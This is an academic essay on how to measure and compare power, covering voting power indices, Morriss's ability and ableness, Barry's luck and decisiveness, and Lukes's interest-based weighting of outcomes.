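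Suppose we give each option a positive weight and rank menus by the sum of the weights. This ranking satisfies strict monotonicity, because adding a second option always raises the total, and independence, because adding the same option to two menus raises both totals equally. But it satisfies indifference between no-choice situations, which ranks all single-option menus equally, only if all the weights are equal. This suggests that the disagreement is over this last condition, which for weighted counts amounts to assuming that every option is equally important.

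### The theorem applied to power

Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, distinguishes power, the ability to force an outcome, from freedom, which is not being prevented from doing or having something. Anyone with the power to do something is free to do it, but people are also free to do many things they lack the power to do. Steiner's U therefore has no obvious place in a measure of power. The woman whose attackers stop her after 100 metres and the man whose disability stops him at the same distance have the same power to walk, even if only the woman is unfree.

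Whether the theorem applies to power depends on what the menus contain. Suppose they contain the sentences a judge may pass in a case. A judge who has to impose eleven months has no power over the sentence, and neither does a judge who has to impose death, so indifference between no-choice situations seems right. If each judge is also allowed to impose ten months, independence implies that they still have equal power. But a judge who can choose between ten months and death has far more power over the defendant than one who can choose between ten months and eleven. Independence fails here for much the same reason as in the car example.

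We could instead list the things that an agent can bring about but doesn't have to. A list with one item then involves a choice between doing the thing and not doing it. An agent who can only order executions and an agent who can only hum have lists of equal length, but obviously not equal power. Independence is more plausible on this reading, but indifference between single items fails. On either reading, the theorem doesn't support counting outcomes.

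### What comparisons of power are for

Carter's other reason for counting was that freedom has non-specific value. Braham suggests that power may have such value too, though he knew of no proper analysis of this. The idea has some appeal when people think about their own power. The economist Frank Knight, whom Sen quotes, described lacking the money to buy something as a "deprivation of power" and thought it a misuse of words to call it a loss of freedom. If power in this sense is a means to whatever a person may later want, the argument from uncertainty applies to it as it does to freedom, with the same limitation.

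But most comparisons of power are about other people. In Morriss's practical use, someone wants to know who can help or hurt them, and they have no reason to be neutral between death and a fine. Questions of responsibility usually concern a particular outcome, such as a disaster, and the other things an official could have done don't make them more or less responsible for it. Morriss's evaluative use is the closest to Carter's interest in freedom, but it refers to citizens' *needs*, and so already treats some outcomes as more important than others.

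Kymlicka's argument also threatens weighted measures of power less. If overall freedom is a good that everyone should have, it is awkward for a theory to explain all its value by the value of particular options. But a ranking of power can be useful to people who don't think overall power is good in itself. A spy agency with enough money to bribe ten officials can choose them by adding up the importance of what each official controls, without supposing that power has any further value.

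Voting power is an exception, and Braham gives it as a case where people care about power apart from its uses. When we design a committee's voting rules, we usually want to measure each member's power without knowing which issues will come up. The standard measures therefore use only the rules, not the issues or the members' preferences.

Even so, Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, describe a continuing dispute over which measure of voting power is reasonable, and compare it to the one about freedom of choice. Suppose a committee needs 51 votes to pass a motion, and its five members have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes. The Banzhaf measure counts the combinations of the others' votes in which a member's vote decides the outcome. There are five of these, out of 16, for the member with 20 votes, and three for each member with 15. The public good index, which the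 economist Manfred Holler proposed, counts only winning groups in which every member is needed to win. The member with 20 votes belongs to two of these, and each member with 15 belongs to three. So the member with 20 votes has more power than those with 15 on the Banzhaf measure but less on the public good index, although neither measure considers what the committee decides.

Once we have chosen a measure, leaving out importance does no harm here, because every member votes on every motion under the same rules. If a member's power over each motion is β and the motions have importance weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the member's weighted total is β(w₁ + w₂ + …). The sum in brackets is the same for everyone, so the weights can't affect the ranking. This argument fails if members have different powers over different issues, as when one can veto the budget and another can veto changes to the parking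 rules.

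## Morriss on importance, needs and wants

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Morriss made importance part of how we compare people's power. He wrote, in a sentence Lukes quotes, that people are "the more powerful the more important the results they can obtain are". *Power, Capability and Ableness* notes that the second edition (2002) keeps the original text and adds a long introduction, so the principle appears in both editions.

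The principle implies, as we would ordinarily say, that the judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than the judge who can impose a fine, because a death sentence is a more important result. Other comparisons are less clear. Suppose one official can close a town's only hospital and another can close any or all of its six libraries. If we compare the most important thing each can do, the first official has more power. If we add up everything each can do, the answer depends on whether closing all six libraries matters more than closing the hospital. Adding also overstates power when results exclude one another, as when a minister has enough money for a bridge or a school but not both.

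The principle also leaves open whose view of importance to use. A planning officer who can refuse permission for a mosque controls something that matters enormously to some residents and hardly at all to others. Morriss seems to answer this largely through his account of why people ask about power.

### Who is asking, and why

Lukes remarks that Morriss is the only author he could find who had asked what we need the concept of power for. Of the three uses Morriss identifies, the practical one is the simplest, because the important outcomes are those that matter to the person who wants help or fears harm.

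Suppose a customs officer in a port town decides which containers to open, and a doctor runs the town's only emergency ward. A smuggler will consider the officer the most powerful person in town, while a resident with a weak heart will choose the doctor. The smuggler and the resident may agree about what the officer and the doctor can each do, and differ only in the weights they give to those abilities.

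Lukes adds that practical knowledge of power has several levels, covering an official's formal powers, what the official can really do for us or to us given their situation and character, and what they might do under pressure. The smuggler would want to know whether the officer takes bribes. Strictly speaking, though, honesty affects what the officer is likely to do, and an honest officer is still able to wave a container through.

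Importance has a smaller role in the moral use. Morriss calls the connection between power and responsibility "essentially negative", since a lack of power excuses people. If a shipment of insulin spoils on the dock, investigators will ask who could have released it in time. The importance of insulin is why they are investigating, but it doesn't affect the answer. Morriss also points out that we praise and blame people for what they do or fail to do, not for their powers.

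Lukes thinks Morriss doesn't go far enough here. He argues that to decide who is powerful, we have to choose which of the many influences on events to focus on, and we choose the people we can hold responsible for *significant* outcomes. On this view, importance helps to determine who counts as powerful before anyone investigates a particular event. That seems true of general claims, such as that ministers have more power than dockers. But it doesn't affect the investigation of the insulin, where a docker with the key to the cold store may be the one person who could have saved it.

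In the evaluative use, someone assessing the town as a whole would ask whether its residents can get the medicine they need, and would care about the customs officer mainly as one of the things that help or hinder the residents. The smuggler, by contrast, would see the same officer as the most powerful person in town, and the investigators would see him as one suspect among several.

Morriss concludes that people who seem to disagree about power may be asking different questions. He observes that the CIA wants to know different things about a society than a fervent democrat who worries about how it is run.

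### The power to meet one's own needs

When Morriss uses the concept of power to evaluate a society, he considers whether its citizens suffer from impotence, which is lacking the power to meet their own needs and wants, and whether they suffer from domination, which is being subject to the power of others.

Morriss insists that impotence and domination need not go together. A farmer whose crops fail in a country without famine relief may be in nobody's power and still be unable to feed a family. Domination without impotence is harder to construct, but Braham describes a slave whose preferences perfectly match his master's, so that he always gets what he wants although he may have no power at all. If we evaluated societies by how many wants are satisfied, we would have no complaint about his situation. Morriss's standard is the citizens' *power* to satisfy their wants. By that standard the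 slave does badly, as the farmer does, because he gets what he wants only when his master happens to want it.

The citizen's own needs and wants supply the importance weights for this kind of evaluation, but needs and wants can point in different directions. One town might have high wages and full shops but poor schools, while another has little to buy but lets anyone study for as long as they like. A utilitarian who cares about people's power to satisfy their wants may well prefer the first town, and a romantic who cares about self-development may prefer the second. Morriss says that the utilitarian who celebrates people's power to satisfy their wants "is not disagreeing with" the romantic who complains that they lack the power to develop themselves.

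Lukes accepts that people use the word "power" for different purposes, but he thinks that people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about where power lies, because they hold different moral and political views. Morriss's view seems stronger in the example of the two towns. Once the utilitarian and the romantic have said which weights they are using, they can agree on what the residents of each town are able to do. They still disagree about which town is better, but that is a dispute about what makes a society good.

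Morriss also holds that we can criticise a society without finding anyone to blame. If people are powerless because of how their society is arranged, and would have more power if it were arranged differently, he thinks this in itself condemns the society, even if nobody intended or foresaw the harm.

Lukes describes large cities where many people can't find decent homes they can afford. This can result from the separate decisions of buyers, renters, lenders, developers and planners, none of whom set out to cause it. For Morriss, the residents' lack of power is enough to condemn the arrangements that produce it. Lukes replies that some of their powerlessness comes from identifiable people, such as discriminatory landlords and corrupt officials. He also counts politicians as powerful to the extent that they could fix the problem and don't. He therefore denies that questions about powerlessness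 and domination are as separate as Morriss makes them.

Lukes is probably right that the two often overlap in practice, but Morriss's test has a more basic problem. Almost any society could give some of its citizens more power by changing its arrangements, often at the expense of others. Rent control may make tenants more able to stay in their homes and landlords less able to raise their income. The tenants' gain is a reason to condemn a city without rent control only if it matters more than what landlords would lose. A critic could argue that it does, because shelter is a need and a higher rental income usually isn't. But that argument depends on importance weights, and on giving needs more weight than wants.

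### Measuring ability and ableness

To evaluate a society, we have to know what people can do in their actual circumstances, which Morriss calls their ableness. According to Beisbart's *Groups Can Make a Difference* (2008), Morriss thinks political philosophers are usually more interested in ableness than in ability. For instance, a government accused of letting people starve can't defend itself by pointing out that they all know how to cook.

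Morriss tried to measure both kinds of power, and voting is the clearest case because the rules define exactly what each person can do. Beisbart reports that Morriss proposed measuring ability with the Banzhaf measure, which assumes that all the ways the other members can vote are equally likely. Morriss also suggested calculating the probability of a decisive vote from more realistic assumptions, and theorists have fitted such assumptions to records of past votes. This probability measures how often a member has a real opportunity to change the result.

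With realistic probabilities, importance can affect the ranking even when every member has the same vote under the same rules. Suppose that a committee of three, A, B and C, decides equal numbers of motions on parking and on health. B is outvoted by two to one on 40 per cent of the parking motions, and C is outvoted by two to one on 40 per cent of the health motions. All the other votes are unanimous. In a two-to-one vote, either member of the majority could have reversed the result by switching sides, but the outvoted member could not. The chances of having a decisive vote are therefore:

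| Member | Parking | Health |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 |

The Banzhaf measure would rank all three members equally, whatever the weights. On the realistic figures, A has at least as much power as the others on both issues, but ranking B and C requires weights. If w₁ is the importance of a parking motion and w₂ the importance of a health motion, B's weighted total is 0.4w₂ and C's is 0.4w₁. B has more power than C if health matters more than parking, and C has more if health matters less.

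### The EPW index

Morriss then developed what he called the EPW index, in a chapter entitled "Measuring Ableness". *The Uses of ‘Power’* (1988), a review article about his book, objects that the index also measures success that falls outside a person's ableness. According to the review, Morriss makes this clear when he introduces the index but later calls it an index of ableness anyway. The reviewer prefers to reserve "ableness" for what Morriss calls "active power".

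The objection is about more than the label, because success and ableness can be very different. Suppose two members of a committee of three agree at nine meetings out of ten, so the third can decide the result only at the tenth. A third member who always shares the others' view when they agree gets the desired result at all ten meetings, while one who always opposes their shared view gets it at only one. The first is ten times as successful as the second, but both have the same opportunity to change a result. An index that gives credit for all this success would rank the first member higher because that member agrees with the others.

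The problem doesn't arise in the same way for ability. Suppose a member votes yes half the time, independently of how the others vote. The member always gets their way when their vote is decisive, and otherwise gets it half the time by chance, so:

success = ½ + ½ × decisiveness

In a committee of three, where decisiveness is one half, success is three quarters. Members with more of one always have more of the other, so measuring either gives the same ranking. The formula no longer holds when members tend to agree with some colleagues more than others, as real committee members do, and a measure of ableness has to include information about those tendencies.

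Morriss could reasonably want to count some results that people get without doing anything. A king whose courtiers bring his favourite breakfast without being asked has power over breakfast, because they would bring eggs if he came to prefer them. The agreeable committee member differs from the king, because the other two would still carry the motion at nine meetings out of ten if that member changed their mind. Braham's slave differs too, since the master wouldn't change his plans to suit the slave. So a measure could count effortless success only when the result would have followed a change in the person's wants. That would meet the reviewer's objection without requiring powerful people to act.

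Later writers on voting, such as Freixas and Pons, often distinguish a voter's success from the voter's decisiveness, which is the possibility of influencing the final result. Brian Barry, whose terms *power and luck* sets out, defines decisiveness as how much more likely you are to get what you want if you try.

But measuring decisiveness alone also gives odd results. Beisbart discusses an example by G. Wilmers in which five people vote by simple majority. There are 32 ways they could vote. Suppose that they never split three to two, and that the other twelve ways of voting are equally likely. No single vote is ever decisive, so each voter's power is zero under these probabilities. The mathematician Moshé Machover thought it absurd to call every voter powerless, since together they plainly decide the result.

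Counting success would again reward people for agreeing with the majority. Each voter would get a high score, because on average a voter is on the winning side five times out of six. Beisbart instead proposes measuring how often a voter could change the result together with others. In Wilmers's example, each pair of voters could have reversed the result in six of the twelve cases by changing their votes together. Each pair therefore has a probability of one half of being decisive, though each member alone has a probability of zero.

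Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness also helps with this example. Under the Banzhaf measure, each of the five voters has a power of 3/8, since the other four split evenly in six of the sixteen ways they could vote. Each voter has the ability to change a result, but never faces circumstances in which they could do it alone. A score of zero for individual ableness therefore doesn't seem absurd, and would be a mistake only if we took it to mean that the voters had no power of any kind.

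### Dowding's criticisms

Keith Dowding accepts that the distinction between ability and ableness is important but criticises Morriss's use of it. One of his criticisms, in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, is that strategic considerations are part of the concept of power. This follows from his relational measure of resources, because what I can do with my resources depends on what others have and how they will use it.

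The evaluative use of power comparisons faces a serious difficulty when people compete for the same goods. Suppose a city has ten vacant flats and a hundred families, each with enough money for one. Any family could get a flat if the others didn't try, so if we examine the families one at a time on that assumption, we'll conclude that all hundred have the power to meet their need for a home. But if they all try at once, ninety will fail to get one. Adding up individual powers, even with perfect importance weights, would therefore greatly exaggerate how well the city enables its residents to house themselves.

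Dowding also mentions studies of US state supreme courts. Where judges vote in order of seniority, decisions go the way of the first voters more often than where the order is reversed or random. Each judge has one vote in either case, so a measure based only on the number of votes needed to win would not capture any advantage from voting first.

The other criticism, that ableness depends on preferences, goes back to Dowding's 1990 paper on the pivotal voter. He later treated the distribution of preferences as a matter of luck, because it determines which coalitions are likely to form. In the example of the flats, too, if most of the families are happy where they are, each of the others is able to move. If all the families become restless, most lose that ableness, though they have no less money than before.

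Braham and the economist Manfred Holler defend a position close to Morriss's, though Dowding considers it subtly different. They argue that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences, because not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. They imagine Robinson Crusoe with an electronic copy of *Treasure Island* and a DVD of a Wagner opera. He would much rather read the book, but he is able to watch the opera.

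Braham and Holler apply this to an example by the economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén. Player a needs the support of either b or c to win. Since a can choose between them, a can offer b almost nothing, and b will accept because the alternative is nothing at all. Napel and Widgrén conclude that b and c are more or less powerless, whereas the Banzhaf measure assigns three quarters to a and one quarter each to b and c. Braham and Holler object that b can still refuse, and that b's reluctance to do so shouldn't count as an inability.

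That is a good answer if b's own reluctance is the only obstacle. But if b refused, a would turn to c, who would accept for the same reason, and a would win anyway. b has no real influence because *c* is willing to take the offer. Braham and Holler deliberately set aside how other people's preferences affect someone's power, so their argument doesn't answer Dowding's criticism of ableness. In Morriss's terms, b has the ability to block a when c is unwilling, but lacks the ableness to do so when c is willing.

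Whether to count other people's preferences seems to depend on which of Morriss's purposes we have. Someone designing a committee's rules has good reason to ignore them, since the members and their opinions will change. A lobbyist who needs one more vote has to know about them. They also matter when we evaluate a society. If every landlord in a city refuses to rent to members of a certain religion, those people can't meet their need for a home, however much money they have. The landlords' preferences are the cause, and a measure that treated the result as luck would leave out one of the worst things about the city.

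## Weighting outcomes by what the powerful agent wants

Outcomes could also be weighted by how much the powerful agent wants them. On this view, if a landowner badly wants to build a harbour and doesn't care what happens to the village school, the ability to build the harbour adds a lot to the landowner's power, and the ability to close the school adds almost nothing.

Weighting outcomes by what the powerful agent wants fits the common idea that powerful people are those who get their way. It also explains why moving air currents doesn't count as power, since hardly anyone wants to move them. An observer who uses these weights has to decide only what one agent wants, not what is good for people.

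But a measure of power can use wants in two ways. Wants can help determine whether someone has power over an outcome, and they can determine how much that outcome counts towards the total. A theory that uses them in both ways may be right about only one.

### Goldman on getting what one wants

In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman wanted a theory that would help answer factual questions, such as whether an elite dominates a country, and moral ones, such as how equality of power relates to justice. He started from the idea that powerful people get what they want.

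A person can get what they want by coincidence, without having power over it. If I want the sun to rise tomorrow, I will get what I want, but I have no power over the sun. Goldman therefore considered hypothetical wants as well. Roughly, a person has power over an issue if it would go whichever way they wanted. I fail this test because the sun would rise even if I wanted it not to.

Goldman also took account of cost. Suppose two neighbours can each stop a developer from felling an old oak. One only has to phone a friend at the town hall, while the other would have to sell her house to pay for a lawsuit. Either could save the tree if she wanted to badly enough, but the one with the friend has more power over it. Timing matters too, since neither has any power over the oak once the developer has cut it down. Goldman discussed cost and timing further in *Power, time, and cost*, a reply to criticisms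 by the philosopher David Braybrooke.

In *On the measurement of power*, Goldman (1974) proposed three similar schemes for comparing how much power individuals have over a given issue. He didn't think even the best of them was ultimately satisfactory. We might use a scheme of this kind to work out which neighbour has more power over the oak, but not whether she has more power overall than someone who controls the bus timetable.

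To compare people across issues, we need weights. The natural way to extend a theory based on wants is to weight each issue by how much the agent cares which way it goes:

overall power = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the agent's power over the first issue, and w₁ is how much the agent cares about it. The hypothetical wants in Goldman's account help determine the p's but not the w's.

### Luck and decisiveness

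Brian Barry gave a fuller account of how people can get what they want without having power. Lukes and the sociologist LaDawn Haglund set out his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Your luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Your decisiveness is what trying adds to that probability, so luck plus decisiveness equals your probability of success when you try.

Imagine that Ana and Ben sit on different town councils. Each council has five members, who vote by simple majority and toss a coin to break ties. On Ana's council, the other four always vote together, and she agrees with them on 90 of 100 motions. She gets what she wants 90 times, and would get it just as often if she stayed at home.

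On Ben's council, a majority of the other four members disagree with him on 60 motions and agree with him on 10, and the four split evenly on the remaining 30. If he stays at home, he gets his way on the 10 and on about half of the 30, or about 25 in total. If he votes, he gets his way on the 10 and on all of the 30, or 40 in total.

| Member | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
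| Ben | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Ana gets what she wants more than twice as often as Ben, but her vote never changes anything. If we weighted her successes by how much she cares about each motion, she would seem to gain power whenever her colleagues happened to support something she cared about passionately. The weights have to apply to what an agent can change, so the objection that Morriss's EPW index counts success is serious.

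Barry also distinguished power from decisiveness. For him, a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome, whether or not they ever meet it. His test therefore varies what everyone else wants, rather than what the agent wants, as Goldman's does. By this standard, Ana and Ben have equal power. Each has one vote and needs two supporters, so each can overcome two opponents. If Ana had three votes, she would need only one supporter and could overcome three opponents.

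The same distinction applies to states. In Lukes and Haglund's example, if Mexico's interests coincide more closely than Costa Rica's with those of the United States, that alone makes Mexico luckier, not more powerful. Such luck can end, as it did for the Taliban when their interests stopped suiting the United States.

### Systematic luck

Some people are repeatedly lucky in Barry's sense. Dowding argues that the structure of society allows certain groups to get what they want without having to act, and he calls this systematic luck. His main example is the owners of capital. Governments have to win the next election, and moving to a socialist economy would be costly in the short term, so they leave capitalism alone even if no capitalist asks them to.

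Dowding doesn't deny that capitalists may have power as well. He says we can tell power from luck by what happens when someone challenges their interests, because only powerful people can respond. He also warns against the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them from achieving their aims. A group may fail to organise simply because each member would rather leave the work to the rest.

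Lukes and Haglund reject this use of "luck". They argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their ordinary business, because governments depend on investment to stay popular. Capitalists' power also varies with a country's institutions, as comparing Scandinavia's welfare states with other countries shows. Past political choices produced those institutions, and calling the result luck treats it as nonpolitical.

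They argue similarly that when a group fails to organise, other people's power can be part of the reason. Workers in the United States find it hard to form unions partly because companies face only mild penalties for breaking the law. In the American South, racist attitudes kept striking white miners from joining with black miners, which helped the mining companies whether or not they had planned it.

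Barry also disagreed with Dowding, who had built on Barry's definitions. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) argued that capitalists collectively have power over governments, and that denying this requires limiting the concept of power arbitrarily. He noted that Dowding was willing to say that voters collectively have this power.

Dowding's own test seems to support Barry here. If a government doubled the tax on profits, many firms would invest less or move abroad, and the government would probably feel the effects before the next election. That is a response, even if each firm considers only its own accounts. But the owner of a single bakery couldn't make the government change course, and benefits from low taxes mainly because larger firms want them too. The title of Dowding's later reply to his commentators, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, describes the baker's position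 well.

### Outcomes that would have come about anyway

In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess what he wants and do it before he asks. They even kill a police officer who is building a case against him, without telling him that the officer exists. The godfather gets what he wants without trying, so he is extremely lucky by Barry's definition of luck. This is an awkward result, because he surely has more power than a boss who has to plead with his men and check their work.

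Abizadeh also denies that people exercise power only when they make a difference to the result. In one of his examples, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, so none of the three made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody exercised any power over the victim. Abizadeh argues that each man exercised power because his push was a necessary part of a pair of pushes that was enough to move the car.

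In another of his examples, adapted from Goldman, a farmer has a machine that can make it rain but can't stop rain. She intends to use it today if she has to, but it rains without it. Abizadeh thinks she has still exercised power, because she made sure it would rain, although she didn't cause the rain. Barry would presumably say that she was lucky today.

This disagreement is mainly about how to describe a particular day and matters less for comparisons of overall power. If it rains naturally on three days out of ten, the farmer can have rain on all ten, while a neighbour without a machine gets it on three. Abizadeh and Barry can both say that the farmer has more power over the rain than her neighbour.

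Abizadeh counts a benefit as power only if the outcome would follow a change in what the agent wants, as the king's breakfast would. The godfather meets this condition because his henchmen would spare the officer if he wanted them to. In another of his examples, someone with a reliable supply of clean water doesn't meet it, because the pipes would still carry water if that person came to prefer kombucha.

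Abizadeh then applies this test to a small business owner who can't move away because of family responsibilities. The government keeps taxes low because hundreds of other owners would leave if it raised them. Abizadeh thinks even this owner has power over taxes. If businesses came to need better-educated workers, all the owners would want higher taxes to pay for schools, and the government would raise them.

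Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, had already criticised an earlier argument of Abizadeh's that raises the same problem. Abizadeh had argued that people who can expect a majority to share their views have more power than people who can't, even if they have no influence over that majority. Ingham and Kolodny imagine a place where 2,000,001 white voters always vote for white supremacy and 1,000,000 black voters always vote against it. Each white voter always wins, but no single vote ever decides the result.

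Ingham and Kolodny reply that if one white voter had voted no, and everything before that vote had stayed the same, white supremacy would still have won. To get a different result, we have to imagine a different past, in which whatever changed this voter's mind changed many other people's too. They compare this to a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. It usually rains when he prays. If he hadn't prayed, the forecast would have been dry and it probably wouldn't have rained, but he still has no power over the weather.

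The objection applies equally to the business owner. If he alone came to want higher taxes, they would stay low. Taxes change with his wants only when some wider change also affects the owners who can leave, so he seems lucky in much the same way as Ana. The objection doesn't apply to the godfather, because his henchmen respond to what he himself wants.

### Coming to want less

Even if we know which outcomes an agent has power over, we still have to decide how much each one counts. If we weight outcomes by what the agent actually wants, people can count as more powerful when nothing has improved for them.

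Suppose a prisoner wants to go free, which matters 8 points to him, and to read novels, which matters 2. He can read as many novels as he likes but can't leave, so he can get 2 of the 10 points, or 20 per cent of what he wants. After some years, he stops wanting to leave. Now he can get 100 per cent of what he wants, so his power seems to have increased fivefold, even though he still can't leave.

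We could use the number of points instead of the percentage. The prisoner's score would then be 2 both before and after he gives up hope, which looks right. But it would double if he became twice as fond of novels. People who want everything intensely would also score higher than calmer people with the same abilities. We could prevent this by giving everyone the same total number of points to divide among their wants, but then the prisoner who wants only novels would score 100 per cent again.

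Lukes and Haglund add that power can shape people's wants. People may stop wanting what they think they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. What they think possible may in turn depend on what a censor lets them read. If the prison governor deliberately crushed the prisoner's hope of leaving, so that he no longer wanted to leave, this measure would imply that the governor had made the prisoner more powerful.

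Goldman's use of hypothetical wants corrects part of this mistake. The prisoner couldn't leave even if he wanted to, so he has no power over whether he leaves, however content he becomes. But this doesn't settle how much weight leaving should get. If it gets zero weight because he no longer cares about it, his lack of power over leaving makes no difference to his total power.

### The power to destroy a city

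Suppose the captain of a submarine could destroy a city with its missiles but has no wish to. If we weight the city's destruction by how much he wants it, this ability adds nothing to his power. Under the same weighting, a captain with the same missiles who wants to destroy the city would have far more power, though both can do the same things.

It might be better to weight the whole issue, as in the formula above. If the captain would be horrified to see the city destroyed, he cares a great deal whether it survives, so his power to decide this would count for a lot. But if he doesn't care either way, that power still counts for nothing, even though his indifference hardly makes him less powerful.

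Abizadeh has a similar example of a tyrant who cares only about obeying his religious adviser. The tyrant is indifferent to his subjects, but their well-being depends entirely on what he does, and Abizadeh says that he exercises immense power over them. Abizadeh explains that the tyrant wants his actions to be effective, and so in a sense favours whatever follows from them. This may explain why the effects count as exercises of the tyrant's power, but not why the power is *immense*, which surely has more to do with the subjects' lives than with the tyrant's satisfaction at being effective.

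Some people do have powers they don't want. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he could not get rid of it. Lukes and Haglund point out that when a judge sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt, the judge's own wants are supposed to be irrelevant. A judge who dreads imposing the death penalty has the same power to impose it as one who looks forward to it.

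Hypothetical wants give the right answer about what the captain can do, since he could destroy the city if he wanted to. But suppose the navy tests its captains and dismisses anyone who might want to fire the missiles. It could then be true that if he had wanted to destroy the city, he would never have got the submarine. This hypothetical changes the past, which Ingham and Kolodny rightly rule out. We have to ask instead what would happen if he came to want it tonight, with his crew and missiles in place, and in that case the city is in danger.

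Other people's responses from tonight onwards, however, do affect how much power he has. If the crew would notice his change of mind and lock him in his cabin, he has less power than he seems to. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (Napel and Widgrén 2005) gives a political example. What a dictator such as Muammar Gaddafi of Libya could buy with his oil money depended partly on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals and machine parts.

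Napel and Widgrén conclude that a measure of power has to take preferences into account, including the agent's own, though they agree with their critics Braham and Holler that power concerns outcomes and not "the utility attached to these outcomes". They use preferences to help work out which outcomes an agent can bring about once everyone else has responded, not to give more weight to outcomes the agent would enjoy. Gilabert defines power as voluntary control over outcomes, which also covers the captain regardless of what he wants. But neither approach shows how much more the city matters than the choice of music in the submarine's canteen.

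### Which hypothetical wants should count?

Giving each outcome the weight it would have if the agent wanted it would leave the weights undetermined. These wants are hypothetical as well, and a hypothetical want can have any strength. The captain could conceivably want to hear jazz at lunch as badly as he could want to destroy the city. If we treat all possible wants as equally likely, each outcome gets the same weight on average, and we are back to counting outcomes. Arrow's method of valuing menus led to counting for the same reason.

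The alternative is to give more weight to wants the agent is more likely to have. Suppose there is one chance in a million that the captain will come to want the city destroyed, and that if he does, he will want it a thousand times as much as he now wants to choose the music. The expected weight of destroying the city is then 1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one thousandth of the weight of choosing the music. By this measure, losing the record player would reduce his power a thousand times as much as losing the missiles would.

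These weights could still be useful to the captain himself. If he is deciding whether to leave the navy for a job in local government and wants to know which would give him more power to do what he cares about, he can reasonably ignore the missiles. But someone who lives in the city has no reason to use his weights.

A third possibility is to weight outcomes by what an ordinary person in the captain's position might want. The city would then matter much more than the music, because most people would care far more about it, whether they hoped to save or destroy it. But they would care mainly because of the people who live there, and those people's lives would matter just as much if the captain were the only person who didn't care about them.

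## Lukes on weighting outcomes by people's interests

In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes weights outcomes by the interests of the people they affect. By this measure, the submarine captain's missiles count for a great deal, whatever he wants to do with them. Interests had a different role in the first edition (1974), where they determined whether someone exercised power at all.

### Power as harm

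In 1974, Lukes started from the idea that all talk of power is about one party affecting another. But people affect each other all the time, so a concept of power has to pick out the significant effects. He thought rival definitions did this in different ways. For the sociologist Talcott Parsons, power meant using authoritative decisions to pursue a society's collective goals. For Hannah Arendt, it was people's ability to act together. Lukes himself said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests.

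What counts as power on this definition depends on what interests are. Lukes described three positions:

- On the liberal view, which he attributed to Dahl and his colleagues, people's interests are the policy preferences they express by taking part in politics.
- On the reformist view, which he found in Bachrach and Baratz, interests also include grievances that people hold but can't get onto the political agenda.
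- On the radical view, which was his own, people's wants may themselves come from a system that works against them, so their interests are what they would want if they were able to choose.

Lukes called the matching views of power one-, two- and three-dimensional. On the first two views, someone who persuades people to be content with a bad deal exercises no power over them, because those people have no contrary preference or grievance. He thought this was badly wrong, and suggested that getting others to have the desires you want them to have may be "the supreme exercise of power".

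### US Steel and the air in Gary

Lukes's main example came from a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that Gary waited because it had a strong party organisation and depended on one company, US Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation.

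Crenson argued that for years US Steel's reputation for power was enough to stop anyone from raising the issue of air pollution, so the company hardly had to do anything. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing about it.

To claim that US Steel had prevented something, Lukes needed a reason to think that Gary's residents would otherwise have acted sooner. He argued that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, and that similar people in East Chicago did act. This is plausible, but the two cities differed in both their parties and their employers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the parties from that of the employers. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities, but Lukes concedes that the correlations he found were rather low, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. A correlation of 0.3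 means that one factor accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other.

### What changed in 2005

Defining power as harm already led to problems in 1974. Suppose a doctor locks the ward to stop a delirious patient from walking out into the snow. The doctor overrides what the patient wants but acts in the patient's interests, so it is unclear whether this counts as power.

Lukes considered two answers. The first was that the doctor has short-term power, which ends when the patient recognises his real interests. The second was that everyone has a real interest in autonomy, so the doctor harms the patient after all. Lukes leaned towards the first, though he saw that tyrants could misuse it, and thought that the second would make nearly all influence count as power. The first also implies that the doctor's power ends once the patient recognises his real interests, even if the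 door is still locked.

By 2005, Lukes considered the definition a mistake, because people can also be powerful by advancing others' interests. Parents and teachers, for example, may use their power to make children more capable. He redefined power in terms of significant effects, so that it covers furthering one's own interests and affecting other people's for better or worse. He now treated power that works against people's interests as one kind of power, which he called domination.

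He also gave up the assumption that each person's interests are unified. A steelworker in Gary, for example, had an interest in both clean air and keeping a job, and the two could conflict.

### The argument from significance

The new definition counts so many abilities as power that the harder question is often how much power someone has. Lukes's argument about this has five steps:

1. The agents we want to compare usually have power over different issues, as a central bank and a supreme court do.
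2. To compare such agents, we need to judge how significant the outcomes are.
3. The most natural way to judge this is by the effects on the interests of everyone involved, including the agent.
4. People disagree about what is in someone's interests, for moral, political and philosophical reasons.
5. Comparisons of overall power therefore "can never avoid value judgments".

In practice, the weighting depends mostly on other people's interests. Lukes says we normally assume that powerful agents' power serves their own interests, though he mentions Susan Strange's argument that the financial power of the United States can end up harming the country itself.

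A historian might reject the third step and measure significance by how much an outcome changes later events, since this seems to require no view about what is good for people. To rank generals above clerks, however, the historian would still have to ask which changes matter. A clerk who assigns seats in an office may affect which couples meet, and so which people are born. After a few centuries, the seating plan could have changed history as much as a war.

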